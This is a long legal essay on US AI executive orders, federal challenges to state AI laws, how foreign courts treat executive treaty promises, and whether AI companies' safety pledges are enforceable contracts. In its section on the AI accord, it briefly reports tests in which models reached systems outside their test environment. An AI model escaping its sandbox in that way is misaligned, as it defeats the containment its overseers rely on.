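The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government demand information from businesses about the country's capacity to produce what its defense needs, and willful refusal is a crime. President Biden's Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to use this power on companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above nearly every model of the time. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

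The duty to report came from the statute, through a demand by the Commerce Department. Critics objected that Congress had written the act for factories and raw materials, and that a chatbot's safety tests have little to do with industrial capacity. Supporters could point to the models' military uses and to the government's broad power to gather information. No court decided the question. The reporting duty had a better chance in court than the tariffs, because the act expressly allows the government to collect information, while the emergency powers act does not mention tariffs. An order requiring a license to release a model would have been much harder to defend under the same statute.

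In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version when Trump took office. If it had, the department would ordinarily have needed a new round of notice and comment to repeal the regulation. Instead, Trump ended the program by revoking the order.

### Order 14365 and state AI laws

Order 14365 does not itself displace state law, but in it Trump told officials to look for other ways to get the same result. The Justice Department was to sue states. The Commerce Department was to deny states with "onerous" AI laws part of their federal broadband money, an amount that Mondaq's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) put at about $21 billion. Other agencies were to consider limiting grants to states that passed no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to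 enforce one during the grant. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The administration's practical argument is that fifty sets of rules cost too much, especially for start-ups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the order as protection against that expense. Its legal arguments are that some states interfere with interstate commerce by regulating beyond their borders, that others violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to say things, and that existing federal rules already override some state laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted a post in which Trump adviser David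 Sacks objected to bias rules, saying models should not have to change truthful output to satisfy diversity policies. The administration has clear authority in one respect, because a president can tell the Justice Department which cases to bring.

Critics doubt that the cases have merit. Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, argued that agencies cannot override lawful state regulation unless Congress has clearly authorized them to. His example was *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Oregon allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to some incurable patients, and the Justice Department issued a rule declaring that this was not a legitimate medical use under the federal drug statute. The Supreme Court ruled against the department. The drug statute at least dealt with prescriptions, while no federal statute deals as directly with the subjects of the state AI laws that the administration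 opposes.

Sylvain conceded that the interstate commerce argument, which succeeded against a New York internet law in the 1990s, has some force, but he thought it weaker now that companies can adjust a service to each state. The Supreme Court weakened it further in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state that regulates AI sold to its own residents can rely on that decision.

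The broadband condition has a different weakness because Congress created the program. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order*, 2026) that the executive branch has limited power to change the terms of a grant on its own. The "sanctuary" ruling of 2018 supports this view. Order 14365 denies the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the Commerce Department would need a basis for the condition in the broadband statute.

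Congress has also considered overriding state AI laws and declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a larger bill, and an attempt to put the ban into a defense bill failed later that year. Justice Black cited a similar vote in ruling against Truman in the steel seizure case. The Justice Department can still sue, because it would only be asking a judge to apply existing law. But the vote would count heavily against an agency that claimed power to impose the same ban. Trump comes close to admitting this in Order 14365, which also tells his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

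The FTC published its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, found that the statement made no serious argument for overriding state law. The commission analyzed what companies claim about their models and reasoned that a company deceives its customers if it secretly trains a model to distort facts. A state law that requires care to avoid discrimination does not require that deception, since the company can disclose what it does. Even a bolder statement would not have bound a court, because an agency's policy statement only announces how the agency interprets the law.

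### The cases so far

The federal government's first court challenge to a state AI law concerned Colorado, the only state that Order 14365 names. Colorado's 2024 statute would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the statute would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

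The department's argument was narrower than the order might suggest. The statute did not count efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, or to redress past discrimination, as discrimination. The department objected that this exception authorized unequal treatment by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department did not raise the law's effect on interstate commerce, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* pointed out. That left xAI to argue the theory that comes first in Trump's instructions to the task force.

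On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. Colorado's attorney general could not begin enforcing the statute until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The legislature then repealed the statute and replaced it with one that measures AI systems against existing civil rights laws. Legislators had been working on a replacement partly because of pressure from the administration, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Trump got much of what he wanted in Colorado without a judge deciding whether the old statute was valid.

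Minnesota banned AI services that make realistic nude images of identifiable people, with a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, claiming that it restricts free speech. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI and arguing that the ban covers conduct that federal law permits, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to*. On 4 September the judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

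Neither case asks a court to apply Order 14365. If xAI wins in Minnesota, it will be because of the First Amendment, an argument it could have made without the order. The order put government lawyers on the company's side. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced that a new Super Intelligence Task Force had absorbed the task force created under the order, including its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group also coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI, so suing states is now one of its several tasks.

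States have responded unevenly. In February the White House opposed a Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, calling it "unfixable" in a one-page memo that gave no legal reason. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had already objected that a national framework should come through Congress. By June states were passing more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A legislator who fears losing broadband money may still vote differently, an effect that would not appear in court rulings.

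### Order 14409 and voluntary review

Trump's next major AI order, Order 14409, instead directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a framework for examining powerful models before release. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director assigns that label based on the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, which the industry argued would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

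Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Section 3(c) of the signed order, however, provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. This only prevents officials from citing the section as their authority for licensing. Congress could still require licenses, and a later president could try to find the power in another statute.

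A developer that stays out of Order 14409's voluntary framework breaks no law. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* predicted that taking part may become close to compulsory anyway, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this prediction some support. It mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Such a demand needs a legal basis outside the order, and a company could challenge that basis in court, though it could not challenge mere disapproval.

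Developers that do take part get little legal protection from the order itself. The agencies must arrange "appropriate" confidentiality and intellectual property safeguards, but the closing clause means a company cannot sue under the order if they fail. It would need another ground, such as a contract, a trade secrets statute or a published regulation like the one that helped Accardi. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who receive early access. A cybersecurity company left off the list would therefore find no standard in the order for challenging its exclusion.

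## How courts in other countries treat an executive's international promises

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in official actions concerning children. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Britain, Australia and Canada ratified it in 1990 and 1991, but none of their national parliaments made it domestic law. The highest courts of those three countries have since decided what legal effect the promise had in a family's dispute with the government, and they reached different answers.

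A court can give such a promise three effects. It can apply the promise as a rule of decision, which settles who wins. It can find that the promise created a procedural expectation, so officials must warn the people affected and hear them before departing from it. Or it can use the promise to interpret an ambiguous statute. American courts have argued mostly about rules of decision. They also use treaties to interpret statutes, under the *Charming Betsy* canon, but they have no close counterpart to the procedural expectation.

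### Ministers make treaties and Parliament makes law

The International Tin Council was an organization of 23 states and the European Economic Community that tried to steady the world price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, who sued the member governments. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989).

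The council's treaty had never become British law. The only domestic rule was a 1972 order that gave the council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". Lord Templeman reasoned that the order made the council a separate legal person, whose members did not owe its debts. The creditors argued that international law made member states liable unless their treaty said otherwise. Templeman saw no good evidence of such a rule and held that a British court could not have enforced it anyway. The government may "negotiate, conclude, construe, observe, breach, repudiate or terminate" a treaty, he wrote, but only Parliament may alter the law. He would have consulted the treaty to resolve an ambiguity in the 1972 order, but he found none.

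This rule is meant to stop ministers from changing domestic law by signing a treaty. They make treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that the Crown holds without any grant from Parliament.

In *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to leaving a treaty. The government argued that it could give notice of withdrawal from the European Union without an act of Parliament, because Parliament had given European law force in Britain only for as long as the treaties applied. Eight of the eleven justices held that ministers needed an act, because withdrawal would remove a source of domestic law and the rights that came with it. Lord Reed, dissenting, accepted the government's argument.

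In a 2015 case about a cap on welfare benefits, Lord Kerr proposed an exception for human rights treaties. He reasoned that the British rule exists to protect citizens from ministers, so it should not stop citizens from relying on a treaty that protects them from the state. The UKSC Blog's *R (SG & Ors) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* explains that, on this view, the children's convention was directly enforceable. No other justice adopted the idea. It is weak because a right for one person usually means a burden or duty for someone else, which ministers would be imposing without Parliament's consent.

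The court closed off that route in *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021). Parents challenging a two-child limit on child tax credit relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which a British statute does bring into domestic law, and argued that judges should apply it in the light of the children's convention. Lord Reed wrote the unanimous judgment of the seven justices. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, British courts should not decide whether the country has broken a treaty that Parliament has not enacted, and the human rights statute does not require them to. Masterman (2021), in *Reasserting/Reappraising Dualism*, called the ruling an "unyielding defence" of the separation between international and domestic law.

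Litigants still look for domestic rules that give treaties indirect effect. In September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted F-35 parts that it could not identify as bound for Israel. The Palestinian rights group Al-Haq challenged the exemption, arguing that ministers had misunderstood Britain's treaty obligations. The High Court in London rejected the challenge in 2025. Tan (2025), in *R (Al-Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary*, asked whether the ruling had ended such domestic "footholds" altogether.

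English judges had also considered and rejected a milder duty for officials. In 1975 Lord Denning suggested that immigration officers should bear in mind the European Convention, which was not yet part of British law. A year later, in a passage that the judge John Laws has quoted, he withdrew the suggestion because officers "cannot be expected to know or to apply the Convention". In 1995 Australia's highest court came close to expecting officials to know and apply an international convention.

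### Ah Hin Teoh and the children's convention

Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian, came to Australia in 1988 and married his late brother's partner. She had four children, and the couple had three more. In 1990 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for importing and possessing heroin, accepting that his wife's addiction had played a part. Immigration officials then refused him permanent residence because departmental policy required applicants to be of good character. A review panel agreed that the family faced "a very bleak and difficult future" but did not think this justified waiving the policy. There is no sign that the panel considered the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Australia had ratified seven months earlier.

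In *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh* (1995), the High Court of Australia ruled for Teoh by four votes to one. Chief Justice Anthony Mason and Justice William Deane accepted the British rule that a treaty creates no rights until Parliament enacts it, but they refused to treat ratification of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as "merely platitudinous or ineffectual". They called ratification a "positive statement" by the government to the world and to the Australian people that its officials would act in accordance with the convention. People could therefore legitimately expect officials to treat children's interests as a primary consideration, "absent statutory or executive indications to the contrary".

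English courts had developed the idea of a "legitimate" (that is, reasonable) expectation for narrower promises. In 1983, for example, judges in London quashed a Hong Kong deportation order because the government there had announced that it would consider each illegal immigrant's case on its merits but had not let the man facing deportation present his. Mason and Deane did not require Teoh or his children to have heard of the convention.

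Mason and Deane limited what the expectation gave Teoh. A lower court had thought the officials should have commissioned reports on the children's future. Mason and Deane considered that this treated the convention as binding law, which would bring it in "by the back door". Officials could still decide against the children, but if they did not intend to treat the children's interests as a primary consideration, they had to tell the family beforehand and give it a chance to object. The convention makes those interests "a" primary consideration, not "the" primary consideration, so heroin trafficking could still outweigh them. The panel's mistake was to start from the character policy and ask whether the family's hardship was enough to displace it, so Teoh won a new decision, though not a right to stay.

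Few officials will write to tell a family that they plan to disregard a treaty, so it is easier for them to consider the children properly. Peter Bayne of the Australian National University made a similar point to a Senate inquiry, saying that officials would have to consult a treaty to know whether they owed anyone a hearing, which "comes very close" to giving treaties the force of law. Justice Michael McHugh, who dissented, thought the expectation was a fiction because nobody can lose an expectation they never held. Justice Mary Gaudron, the fourth member of the majority, gave the convention only secondary importance, so the reasoning about ratification had less support than the outcome.

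### The disclaimers

The foreign minister, Gareth Evans, and the attorney-general, Michael Lavarch, responded within five weeks. The Parliament of Australia's *Treaties and Domestic Law* records that on 10 May 1995 they declared that entering a treaty "is not reason for raising any expectation" that officials would follow it. Australia was party to about 920 treaties, and the ministers complained that officials could not tell which ones were now relevant to which decisions. They added that the government remained fully committed to its treaty obligations. The government was therefore assuring other countries that it would keep its promises while telling Australians not to rely on them. Senator Sid Spindler said this presented "a two-faced image to the world".

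Mason and Deane had allowed for such a statement with their exception for "executive indications to the contrary", but it was doubtful whether a blanket notice covering every present and future treaty could qualify. The government therefore also introduced a bill to remove the expectation. That bill lapsed. The next government issued its own disclaimer in 1997 and twice introduced a bill with different wording. The last bill passed the lower house in May 2000, according to Human Rights Watch (2001), which opposed it. The Senate broke off its debate in April 2001, and the bill never became law.

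Only South Australia passed legislation, the *Administrative Decisions (Effect of International Instruments) Act 1995*. Under the act, a treaty without domestic force "cannot give rise to any legitimate expectation" about decisions under state law. The act was still in force in July 2026, although Lacey's *In the Wake of Teoh* (2001) doubted that the *Teoh* ruling had ever applied to state officials.

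### The High Court's second thoughts

Judges weakened *Teoh* more than politicians did. In *Re Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs; Ex parte Lam* (2003), the High Court of Australia heard the case of a Vietnamese refugee who faced deportation after being convicted of heroin trafficking. The immigration department had written that it wished to contact the person caring for his two children, but it had not done so when the minister cancelled his visa. The carer had already sent a letter, and the refugee could not name anything she would have added. All five judges ruled against him because he had lost no opportunity to make his case.

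Four of them also questioned *Teoh*. McHugh and Justice William Gummow thought a court could reasonably infer what Australians expect when they arrive at a football ground with the entrance fee, but that inferring they expect officials to follow any treaty the government ratifies was quite another matter. They also found the ruling inconsistent, because Australian law did not require officials to consider an unenacted treaty, yet the court in *Teoh* had faulted them for not warning people that they would leave it out. Justice Ian Callinan called "legitimate expectation" a complete misnomer for what the court had found in Teoh's case.

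These remarks did not overrule *Teoh*. The minister's lawyers had not attacked the decision directly, and the refugee lost for other reasons. But as *A Prelude to the Demise of Teoh* observed, McHugh's dissent now seemed to have majority support. According to LSJ's *The latest from the High Court* (2016), the court held in 2015 that the concept of legitimate expectation was unnecessary and unhelpful, and that judges should instead ask what a fair procedure requires.

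An Australian official may still have to consider an argument based on a treaty if the person affected raises it. In *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), the High Court held that an official had to read and evaluate a man's argument that deporting him could breach Australia's duty not to return people to persecution. The duty itself was not a mandatory consideration, because Parliament had not enacted it. The Federal Court of Australia applied the same reasoning to the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 2023.

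### Treaty values in Canada

Mavis Baker, a Jamaican domestic worker, had lived illegally in Canada for eleven years and had four children there. She asked, on humanitarian and compassionate grounds, to apply for residence without leaving the country. The immigration officer's notes dwelt on the number of her children and the strain she would put on the welfare system, and his superior refused her request.

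In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Mavis Baker. Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé did not accept that ratifying the Convention on the Rights of the Child had given Baker any special procedural expectation. She asked whether the immigration officer's refusal of Baker's application was a reasonable use of a power that Parliament had granted for compassionate reasons. The values in international human rights law could help answer that question, even though the convention was not part of Canadian law. Those values, the purpose of the statute and the minister's own guidelines all supported giving serious weight to children's interests. The officer had dismissed those interests, so the decision was unreasonable.

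The Australian department could have satisfied the court in *Teoh* by giving written notice and a hearing. *Baker* required Canadian officials to take the children's interests seriously in the decision itself. Ministers cannot easily avoid *Baker* by issuing a public statement, because judges use the treaty to help interpret Parliament's legislation. Two of the seven judges in *Baker* objected that this let the executive achieve through interpretation what it could not do without Parliament. The objection has some force, but the treaty was only one of three supports for the result, and Mavis Baker might well have won without it.

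### Direct application in the Netherlands

Dutch courts apply some treaties directly when deciding cases, without any statute. The Dutch parliament normally has to approve a treaty first, so direct application does not let ministers make law alone. Article 93 of the constitution, given in English in the *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), requires that a provision "may be binding on all persons by virtue of [its] contents" and that the government has published it. Under Article 94, such a provision prevails over any conflicting statute, whichever came first, whereas in the United States the later of the two prevails. Dutch courts may not review a statute against their own constitution, so a treaty often protects a Dutch litigant better than the constitution does.

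In 2011 the Dutch government exempted cafés with no staff and less than 70 square meters of space from its smoking ban. A non-smokers' group sued, relying on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and in 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court held the exemption illegal. The court found the treaty's smoke-free rule detailed enough to apply directly, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands*.

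That rule obliges governments to "adopt" measures "providing for protection from exposure to tobacco smoke" in indoor public places. An American judge following Chief Justice Roberts in *Medellín* would probably read it as a promise of future legislation. The Dutch court held that judges can apply such a rule directly if the treaty fixes the result clearly enough, even when the government is free to choose its measures.

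A different article of the same treaty failed the test in 2015, when a Dutch court ruled that campaigners could not enforce it. That article requires governments to protect their tobacco policy from the industry's interests. Lower courts do not always agree on what is clear enough. In 2016 a court in The Hague denied direct effect to the same smoke-free rule that the Supreme Court had applied two years earlier, a decision that the University of Groningen's *The Hague Court ruling of 14-09-2016* described as somewhat surprising. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2018.

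### A minister's declaration on AI safety

Suppose a minister signs a summit text like the Bletchley Declaration, stating that governments intend to test frontier models before public services rely on them. The minister's department then uses an untested model to screen visa applications, and a rejected applicant sues.

| Country | Rule of decision | Procedural expectation | Aid to interpretation |
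|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Only if officials also promised applicants a particular procedure | Probably none |
| Australia | No | Arguable under *Teoh*, very unlikely since *Lam* | Weak |
| Canada | No | Only from a specific promise about procedure | Possible, with less weight than a treaty |
| Netherlands | No | Only from a specific promise to the applicant | Possible, alongside a binding treaty |

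Article 93 of the Dutch constitution covers resolutions of international institutions as well as treaties, so a binding decision by an international organization could count as a rule of decision in a Dutch court, but a statement of intent by ministers at a summit would not.

The most interesting argument for an applicant relying on a non-binding declaration would come from the Australian case *Teoh*. The convention in that case was not domestic law either, and the expectation that the government would follow it came from the government's "positive statement" to the public. A declaration is also such a statement. But Mason and Deane gave weight to ratification because it committed the country to accepted standards. A government that deliberately chooses non-binding words has arguably included in the document itself the "executive indication to the contrary" that defeats the expectation.

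The applicant would have a much stronger case with a domestic promise. In 1999 the English Court of Appeal held a health authority to its assurance that a few severely disabled patients could live in a particular home for life. English courts also expect officials to follow their own published policies unless they have a good reason not to. If the minister had copied the testing commitment into the guidance for visa officers, the applicant could rely on the guidance instead of the declaration.

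British courts give declarations the least weight as an aid to interpretation. Bicknell (2024), in *International Law in Human Rights Cases before the UK Courts*, found that the Supreme Court now dismisses non-binding international texts and unenacted treaties as irrelevant. Canadian judges may consider non-binding texts but give them less weight than treaties that bind Canada.

A declaration might matter more in the Netherlands, though to a different claimant. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and used international climate statements, some of them non-binding, to work out what the convention required. People threatened by a dangerous AI system could similarly cite a declaration as evidence that their government knew of the risk, but they would still need the convention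 to win.

The Council of Europe's AI convention could give Dutch judges something firmer to apply if it enters into force for the Netherlands. Its duty to "adopt or maintain" measures would probably defeat a claim in the United States, but would not by itself do so in the Netherlands. The clause on procedural guarantees for people whose rights AI significantly affects has the best chance of direct application because it requires a result, whereas another clause only has governments "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with a machine.

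## What the AI companies promised, and whether the promises are contracts

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made three main sets of promises to governments: at the Biden White House, at a summit in Seoul, and in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made these promises voluntarily, but most contracts are also voluntary and can still be binding. Whether a court would enforce the promises depends on their wording and on what, if anything, the companies received in return.

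### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, adopted them in September. The companies promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to publish each system's abilities, limits and safety evaluations, as Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* recounts.

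The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market that July. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* found the text vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. The companies wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Diplomats use "intend" when they want to avoid a legal duty, and the word is no more binding here.

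A year later, *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* reported some results, including that four of the signatories had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that promotes discussion of AI safety. But Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that without comprehensive legislation the United States could only demand that the companies follow through.

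*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero may mean only that a company disclosed nothing, since companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies' security is weak, because the commitments gave nobody a right to check.

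At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised that, before a summit in Paris the following February, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks, including thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agreements reached in Seoul were not binding.

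By March 2025, only 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, including xAI, whose framework was a draft, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Later that month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The deadline made it easy to see which companies were late with a framework, but missing it had no legal consequence.

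### What the Accord commits the companies to

President Trump signed the Accord in September 2026 alongside executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump published the document, a single page plus a page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social.

The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. In the first, a company's internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work,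 and in the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Connor Martin negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. He analyzed the Accord's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin observed that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He found "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to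 establish standards and best practices".

Martin did not discuss a stronger sentence. The signatories said that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and that, whether or not the law requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" must mean implementing the controls and audits. A plaintiff would start with that sentence because it expresses a commitment rather than an opinion, as "we believe each company should" does.

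Even so, the companies did not specify what they were committed to. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, prescribe tests or require anyone to publish the results. The Accord also gives the government no say in choosing auditors, so a company can choose and pay its own.

### The December milestones

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The Force is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, and its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Neither coordinating policy nor writing a report includes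 the power to make companies keep the Accord.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House issued a statement that included dates. The table draws on the parts of that statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

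| Subject | Accord, September 2026 | White House statement, December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company "should" implement them | Companies "agreed" to announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | Not mentioned | Companies "committed" to having them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Each company "should" have one | Companies "agreed" to form one | 31 December 2026 |
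| Outside auditor | Each company "should" work with one | Companies "agreed" to hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Each company "should" designate one | Companies "will aim" to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |
| Meetings on shared standards | Companies "will" meet regularly | No date reported | None |

In contract law, "agreed" and "committed" express a promise equally well. "Will aim" is weaker, because a company that tries to convene its board committee and fails has still done what it said. The reason for this caution may be that a board of directors ordinarily creates its own committees, so the executives who deal with the White House cannot guarantee that one will meet.

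The controls themselves, the most important layer, still have no completion date, and the companies need only announce a plan for them by 31 December. The January promise concerns "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which each company could write for itself. The quoted wording on auditors also omits the word "independent", which the Accord had used.

The White House chose all these verbs. Its statement is unsigned, unlike the Accord, and it describes what the companies agreed to at a meeting, so anyone suing over it would have to prove what each company's representatives had said.

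### The elements of a contract

Someone who claims to have a contract with the federal government must show that both sides intended to make a contract, that they agreed on definite terms, that each gave something in exchange (which lawyers call consideration), and that the official who acted for the government had authority to bind it.

Courts judge intent by what people said and did, not by their private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he would sell his farm for $50,000, then claimed he had been joking over drinks. The state's highest court ordered the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The outward evidence about the Accord mostly suggests that the companies did not intend to be legally bound. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of self-policing. The companies' remark that it may make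 sense to turn the steps into law also implies that no legal duty existed yet. A plaintiff could reply that executives do not usually fly to Washington to sign something meaningless, but governments also hold ceremonies for non-binding agreements, as 35 did for the Helsinki Accords.

The terms must be definite enough for a judge to recognize a breach and work out a remedy. In a 1981 New York case, a lease let a shopkeeper renew for five years at a rent "to be agreed upon". The two sides could not agree, and the state's highest court refused to set the rent. The Accord's promise to meet and establish standards has the same gap, since the companies still have to write the standards. Some courts would enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith, so a company that never attended a meeting might be in breach, though it is hard to see what loss anyone could prove. A court would also have difficulty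 measuring whether controls are "robust".

The December promise to hire an outside auditor is much more definite, because on 1 January 2027 a judge could check whether a company had one. If the White House had put that promise in a signed agreement and given the companies something in return, it might well be enforceable.

The clearest obstacle to a contract between the companies and the government is the lack of consideration. The Accord does not address the government's role, a gap that the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes. Lighter regulation could arguably count as consideration, but there is no sign that Trump promised it, and the companies' hope of good treatment does not create a bargain.

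Consideration is easier to find among the companies, because one company's promise can be given in exchange for another's. On that theory Google could sue Meta for failing to hire an auditor. But Google would have to show that the six companies meant to give one another the right to sue and that Meta's failure had cost it money, and neither looks likely.

Whether someone can hold the government to a promise depends partly on the authority of the official who made it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a federal insurer told Idaho farmers that their policy would cover spring wheat planted on land where winter wheat had failed, although a regulation excluded such crops. When drought destroyed the wheat, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the insurer owed nothing, because people who deal with the government must find out the limits of an official's authority for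 themselves. A president has far more authority than a crop insurance agent, but Trump's authority could matter only if he had promised the companies something.

### Why the president's signature changes nothing

The Accord that Trump signed is a text in which companies describe their own conduct. The phrase "each of our companies" cannot include the United States, and Trump's signature does not supply the missing terms or consideration. The Accord is not an executive order, because it does not direct any official to do anything. It is also not an executive agreement, because that requires another government as a party.

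The companies may value the signature more as protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI developers could cooperate on safety. Martin thought Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a signal that federal enforcers would not challenge such cooperation. They might hold back, since a president can influence which cases the Justice Department brings. But private plaintiffs can bring antitrust suits too, and Crowell & Moring notes that some have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

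A president's informal approval would be a poor defense to those suits. In the 1930s, large oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to raise its price, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court said that officials who "winked at" the scheme could not make it legal, because the companies had not followed the procedure Congress set for obtaining approval. The only clause in the Accord that uses the word "will" therefore exposes the companies to more legal risk than any of its safety promises.

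### People who relied on the promises

A promise without consideration can still be binding under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. The person who made it must have had reason to expect someone else to rely on it, the other person must have relied on it, and enforcement must be necessary to avoid injustice.

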